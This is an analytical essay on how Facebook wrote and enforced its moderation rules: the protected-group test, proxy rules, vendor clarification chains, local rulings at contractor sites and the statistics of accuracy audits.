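The leaked documents are of different kinds, so their page counts are weak evidence that the rulebook grew enormously until 2018 and then shrank. Derkaoui had a vendor worker's manual, while the Times received slides and spreadsheets from several parts of the company. Willner's longer rulebook was older than Derkaoui's manual. The leaks are better evidence of how Facebook wrote its rules than of how many it had. At least two of the leakers also had a grievance or a warning to deliver, which may have affected what they leaked, although Facebook confirmed that the Times's documents were authentic.

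### Why Facebook protected "white men" but not "black children"

A month after the Guardian's 2017 articles, ProPublica published the test that Facebook's moderators used to decide which groups the hate speech policy protected. On one training slide, moderators had to pick the protected group from female drivers, black children and white men, and the correct answer was white men.

A moderator first breaks a group down into its traits; white men, for example, are white and male. The moderator then checks each trait against Facebook's list, which in 2017 consisted of race, sex, gender identity, religious affiliation, national origin, ethnicity, sexual orientation, and serious disability or disease. The group is protected only if every trait is on the list. Otherwise it counts as a "subset," and users may say much harsher things about it.

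| Group | Traits on the list | Traits not on the list | Protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | White, male | None | Yes |
| Black people | Black | None | Yes |
| Black children | Black | Children | No |
| Female drivers | Female | Drivers | No |
| Radicalized Muslims | Muslim | Radicalized | No |

If the group was protected, the moderator then looked for an attack. ProPublica's *Facebook's Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, a follow-up later that year, lists seven types: calls for exclusion, calls for violence, calls for segregation, degrading generalizations, dismissing, cursing and slurs. Under this test, an extra trait could remove a group's protection but never add any, so a slur against black people broke the policy, while the same attack on black children could stay up.

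In June 2017, after a terrorist attack in London, the American congressman Clay Higgins wrote of "radicalized" Muslims that people should hunt them down and kill them all. Under this test, Facebook's moderators left his post up because it targeted only a subset of Muslims. A month earlier, the poet and activist Didi Delgado had written that all white people are racist. Moderators removed her post and Facebook disabled her account for seven days because she had attacked a whole race.

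A person familiar with the decision told ProPublica that Facebook left subsets unprotected because some of them, such as female drivers, did not seem especially sensitive, and the default was to allow speech. Protecting every group with at least one trait on the list would have banned jokes about female drivers and protected white supremacists, because that group is defined partly by race. Distinguishing those groups from black children requires the kind of value judgment that Willner had tried to take away from moderators.

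Critics of the slide often combined two separate complaints. One was that Facebook treated all races and both sexes alike. Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, said this approach would protect the people who least needed it. Facebook had chosen this view of equality, and a company can hold that view and apply it accurately. The other complaint was that the rules left black children unprotected. No plausible purpose for a hate speech policy justifies protecting black adults but not their children, and neither does Facebook's view of equality.

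The people who wrote the subset rule with female drivers in mind probably did not think about black children. If so, the rule was brittle from the start. But whoever made the slide had certainly thought of them, so from then on some people at Facebook knew about the result and were teaching it. If they included anyone on the policy team, Facebook was applying a bad rule as intended, and the problem was no longer drift.

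The list also produced strange results for groups with a single trait. In Phoenix, Newton found that a moderator had to leave up a post saying that autistic people should be sterilized, because autism was not a protected characteristic. A post saying the same about men would have come down. Although the subset rule doesn't apply to these posts, the logic is the same, because the decision depends on whether a trait is on the list and not on how much harm the post might do. Governments have sterilized disabled people by force, which makes the result look backward. The 2017 list included serious disability, so either Facebook or Cognizant had apparently decided that autism did not qualify, but it is unclear which.

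After ProPublica's article, Facebook added age to the list, which protected black children. But a group still lost protection if one of its defining traits was not on the list. At the end of 2017, attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers were still acceptable, because poverty, beauty and occupation were not listed. Later versions of the public standards fixed most of the problem by changing the rule to cover subsets of protected groups in general, except for people described as having committed violent crimes or sexual offenses.

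### Proxies in place of judgment

A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for something harder to judge. Most of Facebook's internal guidance consisted of proxies. The table lists six, each with a kind of case in which it would mislead a moderator.

| What Facebook wanted to identify | What moderators looked for | Where the proxy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Public figures, who have less protection from abuse | More than 100,000 followers on a social media platform | A private person whose video happens to become popular |
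| Art, as opposed to pornography | Whether someone made the sexual image by hand | The same drawing made on a tablet |
| Language that dehumanizes migrants | Nouns such as "filth" | The adjective "filthy", which users could write |
| Bullying of a private person | A report from someone who says the post is about them and unwelcome | A false report meant to silence a critic |
| Mass murderers, whom users may not praise | A minimum number of victims | A gunman who fires into a crowd but kills too few people |
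| Support for a banned group | Its name or logo, or an approving emoji | News, mourning, sarcasm or charity work |

Some of these proxies are sensible. Moderators cannot investigate whether a stranger is famous, and follower count is at least related to fame. The bullying proxy was a deliberate guess. Hoffman knew that bullying usually involves a difference in power and a history between two people, neither of which a moderator can see. He was certain that people gamed the rule, and said he still did not know whether Facebook had made the right call.

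Emojis are a weaker proxy because their meaning depends heavily on tone. Under the moderator guidelines leaked in 2018, any of a dozen emojis could already turn a mention of a banned group into forbidden support, as could words like "brother" and "comrade". But people also use approving symbols sarcastically. Facebook had made similar mistakes with words. After Russia occupied Crimea in 2014, many Ukrainians found that Facebook was removing their posts. The company's policy director for the region admitted to a small number of wrongful removals, all involving ironic language that looked like hate speech.

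The best-known failure came from Facebook's list of banned groups. According to the Times, moderators were once told to take down appeals raising money for victims of a volcano in Indonesia because one of the sponsors was on the list. On its face, the removal had nothing to do with preventing violence. A violent organization can gain money and followers by running a charity, and a company might reasonably refuse to help. But that argument depends on what the group does and where the money goes, and a moderator who recognizes a name on a list does not have to consider either question.

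Sana Jaffrey, who studies Indonesian politics at the University of Chicago, said the bans covered hard-line religious groups that represent a significant part of society in much of Asia and the Middle East, so Facebook was in effect shutting down one side of a national debate. In Sri Lanka, Facebook removed posts commemorating Tamils who had died in the civil war because it banned positive mentions of Tamil rebels. Users could still praise the government's forces, which had also committed atrocities.

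When a proxy failed publicly, Facebook often added an exception. It had long removed a famous photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack in Vietnam, because its rule against nudity depended on what the picture showed. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar studying how technology companies moderate speech, told ProPublica that moderators had probably deleted it thousands of times. Facebook relented in 2016, after Norway's leading newspaper protested on its front page. By 2017 the company had "terror of war" guidelines that allowed newsworthy exceptions, but not for child nudity in images of the Holocaust. Facebook may have had reasons for this distinction, but the best argument for allowing the Vietnam photograph was the public's interest in seeing historical atrocities, and that seems to apply equally to the Holocaust images.

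### The case for rigid rules

Facebook had good reasons for wanting rules of this kind, although a list of the worst ones can make them all look foolish. Most critics have not explained how else more than ten thousand moderators could have done the job.

Broad standards became detailed rules mainly for the sake of consistency. If two people post the same joke, and one keeps her post while the other loses her account, the second has a fair complaint even if nobody can say which decision was right. If forty college students could not agree on what is racist, a standard like "remove racist speech" would have meant something different in each vendor's office.

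Rules can also limit the effect of a moderator's own opinions. A moderator who has come to believe conspiracy theories, as some in Phoenix reportedly had, cannot safely apply a standard about which ideas are dangerous, but might still count followers or recognize a logo correctly. Willner defended the old rule against praising violent resistance to an occupation on similar grounds, saying that Facebook "didn't want to be in a position of deciding who is a freedom fighter". Moderators deleted posts by journalists and activists in places like Kashmir and Western Sahara under this rule, which Facebook later dropped. Still, moderators' own opinions on Kashmir might not have been a better guide.

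The practical argument for rules is that moderators can learn and apply them quickly. Moderators told the Times they had eight to ten seconds for each post, although Facebook said they had ample time. Ten seconds may be long enough to check for a slur, but nobody can weigh a remark's history and likely effects in that time. Facebook could also teach thousands of recruits a list of rules in a few weeks. Good judgment about politics in a dozen countries takes years to acquire, and many moderators left after a few months.

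Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that rules also allocate power among decision-makers. A strict rule keeps the decision with the people who wrote it. At Facebook, those people worked for the company, could consult outside experts, and had to answer to journalists and governments. A looser standard would have passed much of that power to the staff and managers of vendors that few users had heard of.

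Perhaps the best argument for written rules is that people can find and correct mistakes in them. Facebook had put on a slide that it did not protect black children, so ProPublica could show this, and Facebook fixed that case by adding one trait to a list. If moderators had gone by their feelings, some might have taken attacks on black children less seriously for years without anyone knowing, and there would have been no rule to amend.

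Monika Bickert acknowledged to the Times that there was "a real tension" between having enough nuance for every situation and having policies that the company could enforce accurately and explain cleanly. She had already told ProPublica that the policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes", and that this was the reality of applying them to people around the world with very different ideas about what is acceptable. Willner said more bluntly that, with many millions of decisions a day, the approach was more utilitarian than people are used to in the justice system and "fundamentally not rights-oriented". On this view, a few absurd results are acceptable if the total number of bad decisions goes down.

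### Where the case breaks down

The argument depends on rules producing consistency. In its follow-up, ProPublica collected more than 900 posts from readers and asked Facebook to explain its handling of 49 of them. Facebook said its reviewers had made the wrong decision in 22 cases, defended 19, and said that in the remaining eight it either had not judged the post or lacked information. Moderators had approved a picture with a caption saying that the only good Muslim is a dead one, yet removed the bare sentence "Death to the Muslims", although both clearly broke the policy.

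These figures can't be used to estimate an error rate, because readers sent in posts that had upset them and ProPublica selected from those. They do show that moderators applied rigid rules inconsistently, probably because the rules were so complex. A moderator with ten seconds can reliably apply an orange-hat rule, but not 200 pages about hate speech with three tiers and special rules for migrants. Each exception made the written policy fit its purpose a little better but gave moderators one more thing to remember. By 2018 Facebook had many of the absurd results that rigid rules produce, without all the consistency they can provide.

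The 19 decisions that Facebook defended show a different problem. One concerned a photo of a black man with a fried-chicken bucket on his head, over a caption in mock dialect about food stamps and watermelon. Facebook said the post could stay because it did not include a specific attack on a protected group. It also defended removing a woman's comment that "Men really are trash". Both decisions followed the rules, so better training for moderators would not have helped. A company spokesperson told ProPublica that the guidelines were sometimes blunter than Facebook would like, because it wanted moderators to apply them consistently across regions and cultures.

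Bias also remained, and some of it moved from the moderators to the lists. According to the Times, Facebook banned dozens of far-right groups in Germany, where the authorities watched the company closely, but only one in neighboring Austria. Anton Shekhovtsov, an expert on the far right, was puzzled that it banned so many American and British groups and relatively few in Russia or Ukraine, where such groups can be more violent. While a prejudiced moderator affects a few hundred posts a day, a gap in a list makes all the moderators err in the same direction on every post about the missing group. An audit that compares their decisions with the list will not find the gap.

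The defense that mistakes can be corrected holds only if someone notices them. Facebook corrected its treatment of black children after a leak and a news story, and its treatment of the Vietnam photograph after a front-page protest. Klonick worried that celebrities, world leaders and other important people had most of the power to get rules updated. A brittle rule that harmed less prominent users could last much longer.

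Moderators were often well placed to notice problems with the rules. Some told the Times about rules that made no sense to them, or that required them to leave up posts they feared would lead to violence. "You feel like you killed someone by not acting," one said. Brian Fishman, the counterterrorism expert who worked with Facebook on these policies, thought the company should consider leaving more decisions to moderators, who may understand local culture and politics better. That might have saved the Indonesian appeal, but it would also have brought back the disagreements that led Willner to write rules, this time among thousands of moderators who had never met.

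## How questions went up and answers came down

However detailed Facebook's rules became, moderators kept finding posts that the rules did not settle. They could get a decision on a single post by escalating it, but they also needed clarifications that told everyone how to read a rule from then on. *Burt's Bush And XXXTentacion's Death*, a September 2019 BuzzFeed News investigation, describes how moderators got these clarifications. It draws on interviews with moderators and hundreds of leaked pages.

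### The route of a clarification

Suppose that in August 2018 a moderator at Cognizant reviews a post mocking the death of an 81-year-old. Facebook prohibits mocking a "premature death", and she does not know whether this one counts. Moderators cannot contact Facebook directly, so she asks her team leader. The site also has a policy team of Cognizant employees who interpret Facebook's rules for everyone else. Such a team typically has six or seven members, including those who oversee the Spanish-language moderators. If the question needs an answer from Facebook, a team leader enters it in a spreadsheet of queries. The answer passes from Facebook's policymakers to the colleagues who communicate policy to vendors, then to Cognizant's senior staff, and then to the moderators.

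The process could fail at every stage. A team leader who answered from memory might be wrong, and Facebook would not learn that its rule was unclear. The policy team could misread a rule, and the error would affect the whole site. Moderators in Phoenix said one middle manager did most of the interpreting, so about 1,000 people depended on how well he understood Facebook's slides. Questions that reached the spreadsheet often went unanswered. Some answers went only to the moderator who had asked, and others later sent up the same question. Answers could take days, and over Christmas 2018 they slowed so much that many moderators believed the Facebook teams overseeing them had the holidays off.

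Many questions never reached Facebook. According to Newton, Cognizant's managers discouraged them, apparently because too many might annoy the client. Facebook was paying Cognizant to handle the work, and many questions might have suggested that Cognizant could not do it. Moderators also had their own reasons to stay quiet, since asking took time and managers watched their speed. One moderator told The New York Times that front-line staff had little incentive to alert Facebook to gaps in the rules.

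Some filtering was unavoidable. If each of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers had sent headquarters one question a month, it would have received about 500 a day, many of them duplicates. A vendor that merged the duplicates and passed on the rest would have helped Facebook. But managers who hold questions back to avoid annoying a client will probably hold back the awkward ones, which often reveal mistakes in the rules.

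Valera Zaicev, a moderator in Dublin whom Barrett interviewed, reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics for the vendor CPL. In his first year he sat in Facebook's building and talked every day with Facebook employees who knew the region. He then moved to a CPL building about two miles away. He said his team leaders and trainers there did not know the region's slurs, political tensions or terrorist organizations, and sometimes knew less than the moderators did. He thought the quality of decisions fell, but his daily target also rose from between 60 and 80 posts to 350, so the distance from Facebook's staff may not have been the main reason. Sitting near Facebook's staff did not guarantee good communication either, since an Accenture team that helped refine policy inside Facebook's Austin offices also complained of a bottleneck.

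### Four places to look for an answer

Moderators could not always wait for Facebook to answer, especially as they could lose their jobs for making too many wrong decisions. Newton found that those in Phoenix drew on the public and internal standards, Known Questions, their colleagues, and posts on Workplace. Until Facebook merged Known Questions into the internal guidance, moderators had to cross-check the two every day.

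The written guidance was supposed to be final, but it rarely covered events from an hour earlier. After a mass shooting, for example, moderators would try to agree among themselves whether a graphic picture should come down or get a warning. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to walk the floor correcting them. Moderators also relied on one another for routine work. One moderator interviewed for Vice's *The Impossible Job* said that on most hate speech posts, people constantly asked each other how they read the policy.

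Workplace ranked posts by engagement instead of date, so an outdated instruction could appear above the one that replaced it. During events like the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video, then tell them in a separate post a few hours later to leave it up. Moderators followed whichever post they saw first. Six current and former employees told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

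Ranking posts by engagement may be particularly bad for corrections. Suppose a manager posts an unclear instruction at 10 a.m., and moderators write 80 comments arguing about it. The correction at 2 p.m. is clear, so hardly anyone comments. A feed that favors engagement will probably show the old instruction first, so a dated noticeboard would work better.

Facebook also sent occasional slide decks on special topics, and some contained embarrassing errors. They misidentified members of the House of Representatives as senators, gave the wrong date for an election, and got the name of the high school in the Parkland shooting wrong. These errors probably changed few decisions, but moderators who know that official material contains mistakes will find it harder to tell whether a strange instruction is deliberate.

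### How often the rules changed

The policy updates arrived every other Wednesday, usually as slideshows of 10 to 20 pages. A moderator who stayed for a year would have received about 26 of them, or 260 to 520 pages. BuzzFeed News reviewed 18 updates from 2018 and 2019 and found that each made sense on its own but mixed unrelated subjects.

The first slide of a December 2018 slide deck brought the vomiting emoji under the rules on bullying. Facebook had classed it as hate speech in some contexts earlier that year. Later slides dealt with pictures of dead suicide bombers, pictures of cannibals without their victims, adults soliciting children, and viral challenges. Moderators had to sort the challenges by risk, with pouring flammable liquid on oneself classed as high-risk and severe coughing as low-risk.

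A single policy could change even faster than this schedule suggests. Vice obtained a training deck on hate speech that listed its own revisions. Facebook had changed it more than 20 times in five months, sometimes several times within a few days, whereas one change per fortnightly update would have come to about 11. Some of the revisions were too slight to require retraining, so the total overstates how much moderators had to relearn. But even a small change could reverse correct answers, as the allowance for recent break-ups in the hate speech policy did for every post it covered.

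Facebook had to keep changing the rules because users invent new slurs and news events raise cases nobody has considered. But with such frequent changes, moderators needed to know which instruction was the latest, and Workplace made that hard to see.

### Three deaths in the summer of 2018

When the rapper XXXTentacion was shot dead in June 2018, he was awaiting trial after his arrest for domestic battery and false imprisonment of his pregnant girlfriend. Some Facebook users mocked his death, while others criticized him as an abuser. Facebook normally had moderators mark mockery of a death as cruel, which blurred the post and sent the user a warning. When Cognizant's moderators raised concerns, team leaders told them to keep marking any mocking post this way, even if it suggested he was an abuser. As a result, one former moderator said, they acted against "completely valid posts" condemning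 domestic abusers.

Cognizant's leaders eventually reported the posts mocking XXXTentacion's death to Facebook as a trend. Facebook told them to do the opposite and allow the posts, because he was a "violent criminal". Moderators complied but were still confused, because the written exemption covered people convicted of violent or sexual crimes, and no court had convicted him. They then applied the new instruction too widely. According to one former moderator, people could make cruel jokes about murder in general as long as XXXTentacion was the punchline.

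The difficult question was whether condemning a dead man's conduct counts as mocking his death. Facebook's answer, as moderators heard it, addressed the man rather than this question. Saying only that condemnation is not mockery would have protected the valid posts without allowing the jokes. Facebook may originally have said something closer to that, since its answer reached moderators through Cognizant.

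Senator John McCain died of a brain tumor two months later, at 81. Users posted memes about the tumor, and moderators had to decide whether his death was "premature". Facebook's public standards of April 2018, which Gizmodo Australia reprinted, banned mocking premature deaths but did not define "premature". Some moderators treated every death as premature, including that of the singer Aretha Franklin at 76. One moderator who worked on appeals remembered a debate about whether McCain's death could count, since he had lived longer than the average American man. Facebook also banned mocking serious illness, so moderators marked as cruel a headline from the satirical newspaper The Onion about Trump giving McCain's tumor a medal.

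Cognizant's managers asked Facebook what "premature" meant only after McCain's televised funeral. A few months later, when hardly anyone was still posting about his death or his cancer, Facebook updated the policy to define a premature death as one "caused by external forces", such as an accident, murder or suicide. Under that definition, users had been free to mock McCain for dying, but not for having cancer.

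Cognizant was slow to ask, but Facebook does not seem to have had an answer ready. Tarleton Gillespie told BuzzFeed News that Facebook acts as if its policies were clear at the top and only had to be conveyed, when users keep surprising it. Passing questions up faster would have exposed the missing definition sooner, but someone would still have had to write it. Facebook's eventual definition is easy to apply but rather odd. It counts a 95-year-old's fatal fall down the stairs as a premature death, but not a child's death from leukemia. This may do little harm, because the separate rule on mocking illness probably protects the child anyway.

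After the actor Burt Reynolds died on September 6, 2018, fans posted his 1972 Cosmopolitan centerfold, in which he lies nude on a bearskin rug with his arm across his crotch. Moderators removed the picture because their rules prohibited visible pubic hair and allowed only nonhuman objects to cover the genitals. Users could not have known this from the April standards, which defined nudity as visible genitals and mentioned neither pubic hair nor arms.

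The next day, a Facebook spokesperson said that the company had removed the image by mistake and that it "does not break our standards", according to Fox News' *Facebook apologizes for removing late Burt Reynolds Cosmo photo, restores image*. Facebook blamed its nudity-detection software. Although Facebook had already told journalists its decision, moderators at Cognizant and Accenture did not hear about the exception until four days later, and they kept deleting the picture in the meantime. The software may well have made the first removals, but moderators would not have needed an exception if the picture had complied with the rules they were using. Nobody at a vendor had to send up a question, so the whole delay was in passing the decision down to moderators.

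This exception lasted longer than the one for Öcalan's prison conditions. On the first anniversary of Reynolds's death, a BuzzFeed reporter posted the picture on Instagram. Software removed it within seconds, but when she appealed, the outsourced reviewers restored it. They had apparently remembered the exception for a year, but nobody had adjusted the software to allow the picture.

### Local rulings

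Vendor staff sometimes settled a question themselves, either while they waited for Facebook or instead of asking. The result was a local ruling, an interpretation that staff at a vendor site made and then followed as if it were the client's policy. One example was the team leaders' first instruction about XXXTentacion, which Facebook later reversed.

Three former moderators told Newton about another ruling in Phoenix. The Community Standards did not explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader declared that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers depressed the other person's skin. Like many of Facebook's own rules, this one used a proxy, treating dented skin as the sign of dangerous choking. The proxy is unreliable because a light grip can dent the skin, and the camera angle can hide the dent from a dangerous grip.

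The team leader may have been trying to apply an existing rule. The April 2018 standards banned fetish content involving acts likely to cause death, and pressure on the neck has some connection with that. But Newton does not date the ruling, so it may be older than those standards. Facebook might have approved the test, but there is no sign that anyone asked it to, and moderators at other sites had no reason to judge the same pictures by the same detail.

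A moderator told The New York Times about a potentially more harmful officewide rule to approve any post that nobody on hand could read. The Times said the rule might have contributed to violence in Sri Lanka and Myanmar, where posts encouraging ethnic cleansing routinely stayed up. Facebook replied that any such practice would break its rules, which included procedures for posts in unfamiliar languages. Justin Osofsky, the vice president who oversaw the vendor contracts, said any corner-cutting probably came from midlevel managers at the outside companies acting on their own.

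The evidence for this ruling comes from one anonymous moderator at an unnamed office. In its reply, Facebook neither confirmed nor denied that the ruling existed, and the Times did not connect it to a particular post. The ruling is plausible, though, because the moderators did not understand every language Facebook supported. According to Barrett, they understood more than 50 between them in 2020, while Facebook supported more than 100. They had translation software for the rest, but it takes time to use and the results can be poor. One of the leaked slides on the Balkans called Ratko Mladic "Rodney Young".

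If the moderator's account is accurate, this was policy drift. The practice affected every post in a language nobody at the office could read, always in the same direction, and it went against Facebook's written rules. It would also have been easy to mistake for Facebook's policy, because Mark Zuckerberg had written in a 2017 open letter that "when in doubt" the company favored letting people share more, which could seem to cover posts a moderator couldn't read.

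### Why moderators could not tell whose rule it was

A former Cognizant moderator told BuzzFeed News that most people at that level could not tell whether a clarification came from Facebook or from someone inside Cognizant. Managers passed on both, and moderators had no way to check with Facebook. Moderators could not identify Cognizant's own rules by their strangeness either, because someone who had learned that a hat may cover a man's genitals but his arm may not would see nothing suspicious in a rule about dented skin. Most moderators left after about a year, so a site would soon lose the people who remembered where a ruling came from, and new recruits would learn it along with the other rules.

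In June 2019 a photograph of a Salvadoran father and his small daughter, who had drowned trying to reach the United States, spread across Facebook. Pictures of violent deaths needed a warning screen, and moderators in Phoenix wondered whether an accidental drowning counted as a violent death. More than 24 hours after the photograph appeared, Cognizant's leaders posted that it did. The next morning they added that a famous picture of a drowned Syrian boy, which had been exempt as newsworthy, should now get the warning too.

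It is unclear whether Facebook made either decision. The second decision withdrew an existing exception, which a vendor had no authority to do, so Facebook was probably consulted. But Cognizant's leaders could have reasoned from the first photograph to the second on their own. The written standards might have settled the original question, because the April 2018 version counted deaths "by accident or murder" as violent in its line on videos, but its line on photographs did not include those words.

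Moderators in Austin had similar trouble with workplace rules. Dwoskin's *Inside Facebook, moderators are waging a quiet battle* reports that they logged in to one system built by Facebook and another built by Accenture, and had an email account with each company. In February 2019 Accenture's managers told them they could no longer keep phones at their desks and would have to take breaks inside the building at certain hours. Sympathetic Facebook employees posted a complaint for them on Workplace, and a Facebook executive replied that the directive was a "misunderstanding" and there were no new rules. The moderators later asked for any new policies in writing. If people working inside a Facebook office could not tell whose rule governed their phones, moderators at a distant vendor site would have had even more trouble with rules about posts.

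The confusion could begin in training. In March and April 2018 an undercover reporter attended training sessions at CPL in Dublin, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook’s Dublin moderators criticised for not removing abusive videos*. The broadcaster's own summary, Channel 4's *Dispatches investigation reveals how Facebook moderates content*, describes trainers telling moderators to ignore racist content in accordance with Facebook's policies. Facebook said that some of the trainers' guidance was incorrect. In testimony published by the Oireachtas (2018), the Irish parliament, the company went through four posts that moderators had left up:

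| Post | Why Facebook said it should come down |
|---|---|
| A video of an adult assaulting a three-year-old | The authorities had known who the child and the attacker were since 2012 |
| A video of teenage girls fighting, posted to condemn it | The mother of one of the girls wanted it removed |
| A comparison of Muslims to sponges | It was dehumanizing |
| A meme about racist violence | It mocked a hate crime |

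These cases do not all show that the trainers departed from the policy. Facebook learned of the mother's wishes from the program's makers, and the moderators may not have known about them. The published hate speech policy listed comparisons to filth, bacteria, disease, feces and inferior animals. The list was not exhaustive, but a trainer could have read it and honestly concluded that comparisons to sponges were allowed. Facebook also had an obvious reason to blame the vendor's training rather than its own rules. Even so, the company acknowledged gaps between its policies and what CPL's staff taught, and moderators who trusted their trainers would have had no reason to suspect them.

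### What Facebook repaired

Facebook responded to the Dublin program by placing its own staff closer to the moderators. Bickert (2018) wrote in *Working to Keep Facebook Safe* that the company had immediately retrained all the trainers in Dublin and was preparing to do the same globally. By August 1, according to the Oireachtas testimony, Facebook's content policy experts were to teach twice-weekly sessions at CPL. Facebook was also sending experienced specialists there for at least six months and reviewing six months of past quality checks for repeated mistakes.

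Facebook also revised the training materials for its review centers worldwide, and said that from then on it alone would draft and approve them. This would make it harder for a trainer's own interpretation to end up in the official slides, but it could do little about questions that arose after training. The McCain and Reynolds episodes took place at other vendors within six weeks of the testimony, and no training material could have anticipated either.

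In February 2019, Facebook said it already held weekly calls with vendors and focus groups with reviewers, and that it planned more focus groups and a summit for the leaders of all its vendor sites. It also promised to communicate policy updates "more seamlessly". The calls and the summit connected Facebook mainly with vendor managers, some of whom had been discouraging questions. Moderators could raise concerns anonymously through a whistleblower hotline, but it was poorly suited to questions about policy wording, such as what "premature" means.

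By September 2019 Facebook had introduced a way for vendors' moderators to suggest policy changes. Facebook presented it as the direct contact moderators had long needed. BuzzFeed News was less sure of that, and reported no figures on how many suggestions moderators had made or how many Facebook had adopted. The channel let moderators bypass the managers who filtered questions, but they might still wait a long time for an answer.

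There is little evidence that these measures worked. Guidance on the drowned father and daughter took a little over a day, compared with four days for Reynolds and several months for the definition of "premature death". But the three questions were not equally difficult, and Cognizant itself may have answered the one about the father and daughter. The moderators who spoke to BuzzFeed News after most of the measures were in place still complained of unanswered questions.

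Arun Chandra, the Facebook executive in charge of vendors, told Barrett in 2020 that negative reports did not match what he saw at the sites. He said he made a point of talking to moderators away from their bosses and heard pride in the work. He declined to discuss the first findings of Facebook's vendor audits. His conversations may have been a fair guide to morale, but they were unlikely to uncover many local rulings, because moderators often did not know which of their rules had come from Facebook.

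## What the accuracy score measured

Facebook's regular check on its vendors' decisions was the accuracy score. According to Newton, Facebook told the vendors to put this score above everything else. The score measured only whether moderators and auditors agreed, and they could agree on a decision that defeated the policy's purpose.

### The weekly audit in Phoenix

In Phoenix, Cognizant's auditors checked 50 or 60 of a moderator's roughly 1,500 weekly decisions, and Facebook's staff rechecked some of those. The target was 95 percent agreement. Cognizant never held that level for long. Its score was usually in the high 80s or low 90s, and was about 92 in February 2019.

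Cognizant had to answer to Facebook for the score, so its auditors had some reason to be lenient. They can't have been very lenient, since the site kept missing its target.

Other sites seem to have had stricter targets. Barrett writes that Facebook generally set its sites a goal of 98 percent. Two former Dublin moderators, Christopher Gray and Sean Burke, told him they lost their jobs because their scores slipped to the mid-90s, about the target at the Phoenix site.

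Auditors also marked an error when a moderator correctly removed a post but picked the wrong reason from a long drop-down menu. Facebook probably had practical grounds for counting these as errors. It published the number of removals under each policy, and it trained some of its detection software on moderators' decisions, so wrong reasons would have distorted the statistics and the training data. A wrong reason may also mean the moderator got the right result by luck.

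This rule made the score lower than the accuracy users experienced. If three of every eight errors in Phoenix involved only the wrong reason, a score of 92 would mean moderators correctly left up or removed posts 95 percent of the time. Neither Newton nor Barrett gives the actual proportion.

### Agreement, consistency and fidelity

Agreement is how often an auditor reaches the same decision as the moderator. Consistency is how often different moderators would make the same decision about the same post. Monika Bickert was describing consistency when she told Vice that reviewers in California and Dublin might differ on whether something is hateful, but could both check it against objective criteria. Fidelity is how often decisions serve the policy's purpose.

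The Phoenix audit directly measured only agreement. To measure consistency, Facebook would have had to send the same posts to moderators at several sites and compare their answers. Fidelity is even harder to measure, because someone has to judge the result without assuming that the site's reading of the rule is correct.

The moderator Miguel complained to Newton that "accuracy is only judged by agreement." He said that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant would count as correct. The table gives the four possible outcomes for such a post, assuming the policy is meant to keep drug sales off Facebook.

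| Moderator | Auditor | Effect on the score | Serves the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes it | Would remove it | Correct | Yes |
| Leaves it up | Would remove it | Error | No |
| Removes it | Would leave it up | Error | Yes |
| Leaves it up | Would leave it up | Correct | No |

If a site has taught both its moderators and its auditors that these posts are acceptable, all the posts end up in the last row, so agreement on heroin sales is 100 percent even though fidelity is zero.

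Gray may have run into the situation in the third row. He deleted a picture of a baby lying limp with its eyes closed and an adult's foot pressing on its chest, because he took it to show a violent death. The auditor thought there was too little evidence that the baby was dead. After a long argument, Gray's decision still counted as an error, and the picture went back up. This account comes from Gray, who was suing Facebook and his former employer. The auditor may well have applied the rule on violent deaths correctly, but it is hard to see why the decision to remove the picture should have depended on whether the baby was dead.

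A local ruling could even improve the score. Before the Phoenix team leader announced the test for pictures of choking, moderators and auditors had presumably disagreed about some of them. Afterwards they could all look for dented skin, so Facebook would have seen agreement go up when the Phoenix site replaced Facebook's policy with its own.

Facebook's check on the auditors was supposed to catch such mistakes, but rare ones were easy to miss. If a local ruling affected one post in 10,000, a site with 1,000 moderators would apply it about 150 times a week. About five or six of those decisions would go to an auditor. If Facebook rechecked a tenth of all audited decisions, its staff would review some 5,500 a week and see one affected by the ruling roughly every other week. They would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

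When the mistake was in Facebook's own guidance, even a complete recheck might not have caught it. An employee who had never seen the exception for Abdullah Öcalan's prison conditions would have agreed with the auditor and the moderator that the post should come down.

In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026) tried to measure how often agreement hides a bad decision. They took more than 193,000 decisions that an AI model had made about Reddit posts and had a second model check whether the written rules supported each one. In about 6 percent of cases, the first model agreed with the human moderators on a decision that no written rule supported.

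The more common problem was that an audit based on agreement would have counted many defensible decisions as errors. When the model left up a post that a human had removed, the rules supported leaving it up about 80 percent of the time. In a sample weighted toward contested posts, the model and the humans agreed on about 66 percent of decisions, but the written rules supported 87 percent of the model's decisions.

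The checking model checked decisions against the text of the rules, so these results don't measure fidelity. A human who removes something harmful that no rule mentions may serve the community's purpose very well. The model could also misread a rule. Still, the results make it hard to treat agreement as a close substitute for following the policy, let alone for serving its purpose.

### How much of the score was luck

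An audit of 50 or 60 decisions is also too small to show reliably how well one person agrees with the auditors. Suppose an auditor checks 55 decisions by a moderator whose long-run rate of agreement is exactly 95 percent. She scores 96.4 percent with two errors and 94.5 percent with three, so she misses the target with three or more.

The chance that she has no errors is 0.95 to the 55th power, or 6.0 percent. The chance of exactly one error is 17.2 percent, and of exactly two, 24.5 percent. These add up to about 48 percent, so she misses the target in about 52 percent of weeks.

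That result is less surprising than it sounds. Someone whose true rate is right at the target will fall below it about half the time under most scoring systems. The small sample matters more for moderators who are clearly better or worse than the target:

| Long-run rate of agreement | Weeks below the 95 percent target |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 92 percent |
| 92 percent | 83 percent |
| 95 percent | 52 percent |
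| 98 percent | 10 percent |

A very good moderator, with 98 percent accuracy, would still miss the target about five times a year. A moderator at the Phoenix average of 92 percent would meet it about one week in six. If Cognizant had combined four weeks of audits, the 98 percent moderator would have missed the target well under 1 percent of the time. It is unclear whether Cognizant did this before deciding whom to dismiss. It offered coaching and a remedial program before dismissing people, but three former moderators told Newton that the program was often a pretext for pushing people out.

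The calculation assumes that every decision is equally likely to be an error, that one error does not make another more likely, and that no errors disappear on appeal. Errors probably came in clusters, because conflicting guidance could lead a moderator to misjudge several similar posts in one day. That would have produced more weeks with no errors and more weeks with many.

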